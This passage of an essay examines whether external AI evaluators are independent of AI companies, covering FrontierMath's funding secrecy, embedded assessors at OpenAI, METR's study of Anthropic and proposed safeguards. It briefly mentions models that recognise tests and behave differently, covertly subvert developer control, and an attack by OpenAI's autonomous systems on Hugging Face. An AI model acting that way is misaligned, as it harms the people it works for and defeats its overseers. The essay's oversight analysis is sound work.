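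Even if safety and ethics researchers never wrote papers together, that wouldn't prove capture. People usually write with colleagues who share their methods and questions, and a mathematician who proves theorems about deceptive models may have little to offer a study of biased hiring software. Capture can also happen in a well-connected field if one company employs the people who connect it. A better test would be to give reviewers from both communities the same anonymized papers and check whether safety reviewers accept weak arguments from their own side that ethics reviewers reject.

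The finding still matters for membership rules. If a few people relay most of one community's criticism to the other, a collective that admits people recommended by existing members will probably hear little of it.

### OpenAI's hidden role in FrontierMath

In one case, a funder's role stayed hidden from people doing the work. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

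On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. That day Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025 someone complained on LessWrong that contributors hadn't known about this support. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing either fact until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

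Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. But OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the lower score isn't good evidence of cheating. The secrecy still did harm, because mathematicians didn't get to choose whether to help a company test its product, and readers of the December result didn't know that the company had seen most of the test.

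Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and data access from the start. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. This is a better safeguard than a promise, because a model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on those 50. But with so few problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only fairly blatant cheating.

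### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to the Forum's work. Universities, charities and individuals can't join, so the Forum has no equivalent of the individual seats that the Linux Foundation once had.

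In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement is much like linux-distros, since each member can use a warning to protect its own users, but linux-distros publishes each flaw, usually within two weeks. Outsiders can read the Forum's technical reports, but can't see which warnings its members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them.

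Private sharing between competitors is also difficult. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, because of social and legal obstacles, AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. Cotra works at the evaluation group METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, publishing more would help the Forum's own members as well as let outsiders check what it does.

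The Forum's members and several philanthropic donors also created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. The fund may well support good work, but researchers who apply to it are asking the companies' own association to pay for checking the companies.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. Severe problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. And models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, argues that late tests couldn't have caught the problem behind a recent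 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of what they agreed to do.

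| Organisation | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These questions are useful, and the assessors have some freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limits it faced.

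Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but work done mainly for a company's staff isn't an outside check on the company, even if it improves safety.

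#### Whom the assessors may talk to

The sharpest criticism concerns limits on assessors' conversations with OpenAI employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

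Assessors can request a document only if they have reason to think it exists. An employee might mention over lunch that a monitor often fails, or complain about it on Slack, and the assessors would then know what to ask for. The approval rule is especially likely to silence worried employees, because OpenAI will learn of their contact with the assessors before they have explained the problem.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that it had asked and how the refusal limited its conclusions. Some rule like this is sensible because employees can be mistaken, but the company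 shouldn't be the only one able to confirm a claim when the records are incomplete.

#### What the assessors may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks of access from early December, including to the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of confidential information. It pays Transluce only for computing, equipment and workspace.

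Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The public therefore won't see results about the kind of system that Apollo thinks late testing neglects most. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers. Transluce will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is one of the best terms in the agreement because it lets readers tell whether a gap in the findings came from the assessors' choices or the company's.

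#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

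A short pilot is a reasonable start, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Apollo considered the scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments to the White House, without mentioning the stronger September pledge.

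None of this shows that OpenAI has captured the assessors. Two of the four have publicly criticised or disclaimed their own terms, which is hard to reconcile with capture. The danger is that readers will mistake a favourable finding about a small part of the company's work for a judgement on all of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, had much more access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR saw internal training measures and the test scores of unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it didn't try those models itself and hadn't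 asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Under other reasonable assumptions, that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

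METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, this material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check METR's guess that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

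METR had far fewer problems with redactions in an earlier exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. A company can describe a model's bad behaviour without revealing how to build a better model, but evidence about why its research is speeding up may come close to revealing that.

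#### What inside access added

The access produced information the public wouldn't otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it left a misleading impression, and METR could show this only because it had read both versions.

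An outside group that can study only the models a company releases may notice months late that AI development is accelerating. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

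#### Has Anthropic captured METR?

Gyges thinks METR was never independent enough to capture. Writing before the November assessment, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, draws on all three routes:

- Money: METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, meaning credit for running their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and that foundation's main donors are investors in Anthropic.
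- Access: Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.
- Closed circle: METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of what a company with thousands of employees is doing. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, which was enough to study one question in some depth but not to supervise the company.

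These are signs of risk, but METR's record is evidence against capture. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, and publicly concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised the sample size and question framing of the survey Anthropic had relied on. The comparison of the public and private August documents was unwelcome too. These criticisms concerned the central claims of both documents, so they went beyond the mild criticism a captured evaluator might publish to look independent.

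The free tokens are a smaller problem than the companies' control of access. An evaluator has to run a company's models, and if it paid for them, its donors' money would go to the company. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't depend on one supplier for all its work. But only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's training data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

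During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Outsiders can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. A member of METR's team also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. The disclosure was proper, but such conflicts will recur because evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts.

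In October Anthropic began a broader arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. This arrangement seems closer to the September promise than OpenAI's, but it is too new to tell whether the evaluators can publish more of their evidence.

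### The case for keeping access narrow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Bostrom would call this a competitiveness hazard, which is a serious concern if the evidence is as revealing as McCandlish believes.

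Evaluators can also be a weak point in security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It is an attractive target because it holds secrets from several competing companies.

The number of extra people matters less. If 3,000 employees can already read a document, and assessors are as careful as employees, admitting six assessors raises the expected number of leaks by only 0.2%. If only 60 people can read the document, the increase is 10%. This difference supports tight limits on the most valuable technical details but hardly justifies excluding assessors from discussions that most of the staff can read.

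Working on site with company devices deals with much of the remaining risk, because the evaluator's own systems never hold the data. Limits on moving between companies, such as the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols, can also reduce the danger that someone will study one company's methods and then take them to a rival.

Giving assessors access to Slack is harder than critics sometimes admit, because its channels contain personal matters, legal advice and unreleased products as well as safety problems. OpenAI could let assessors read the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents, and record any it excluded. The security argument is weakest for the rule that employees need approval to talk to assessors. If assessors keep the details confidential, an unapproved employee who wants to report a broken monitor poses no obvious security risk beyond that of an approved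 one.

### Proposed safeguards

#### Publishing the terms and the evidence

An evaluator can publish its contract terms without revealing anything about how a model works. Transluce will describe its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo insisted on a similar right. At a minimum, readers need to know who paid, who chose the staff, what the company refused and who could remove text. Epoch's contract for FrontierMath would have caused much less trouble if it had let Epoch disclose this from the start.

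Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible too, because otherwise nobody can check their work. A company could hire a friendly evaluator, and the conclusion alone wouldn't show how little work had gone into it. Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, since they gain much less from faster development. The proposal is convincing for tests of bad behaviour, but it can't fully solve the problem in METR's November assessment, where the best evidence was also the most sensitive.

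When evidence is not published in full, a second group could read the full version and state whether it supports the conclusions. Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee partly does this, although the foundation controls OpenAI. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision about what to disclose away from the company. But a subpoena can serve political ends, and it would expose the secrets to more people.

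#### Choosing evaluators independently

A company that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient one without corrupting anybody. Suppose five honest evaluators would miss a serious problem 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time because they use different methods. If an independent body assigned one of them at random, the chance of missing the problem would be 30%. If the company picked the most lenient one, the chance would be 50%.

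Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI approves each assessor and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds for rejecting a person, but a company could use them as a pretext. An independent body could choose the evaluator and let the company object only on those grounds, with written reasons. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, but they would be more reassuring if someone else applied them.

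Gyges wants to go further. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about METR's legal position, but a government supervisor would need staff who understand AI training, and would probably recruit them from the same small circle.

Governments have begun to apply some pressure. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so each company will choose its auditor before it knows the standards. The deadline should at least produce six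 contracts that outsiders can ask to see. It also covers companies that have so far revealed less about outside evaluation than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the condition that findings must influence the company's decisions, which neither a deadline nor a good selection process guarantees. The company could, for example, state in advance which findings would delay a training run or a release. An evaluator could then report whether the company had kept its word.

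#### Protecting researchers from retaliation

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, and a company's terms of service may forbid outsiders from running tests that would reveal a dangerous flaw in its public products. A researcher who runs them anyway risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith under published disclosure rules, and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it.

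The main reason for companies to hesitate is that an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, so that a company can't exclude someone merely for being critical. As with other vetting by institution, people without one may go unprotected. An appeals process for suspended accounts would help them by letting them show afterwards what they had been testing.

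A company's promise not to sue doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records, and the company can withdraw the promise. Legal protection would last longer. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers, but outside assessors aren't employees. An assessor's contract could forbid the company from ending access because of an unfavourable finding, and require disputes to go to an independent arbitrator. The company's right to redact shouldn't apply to confidential reports to a regulator, so that an assessor who finds an urgent danger can report it without breaking the contract.
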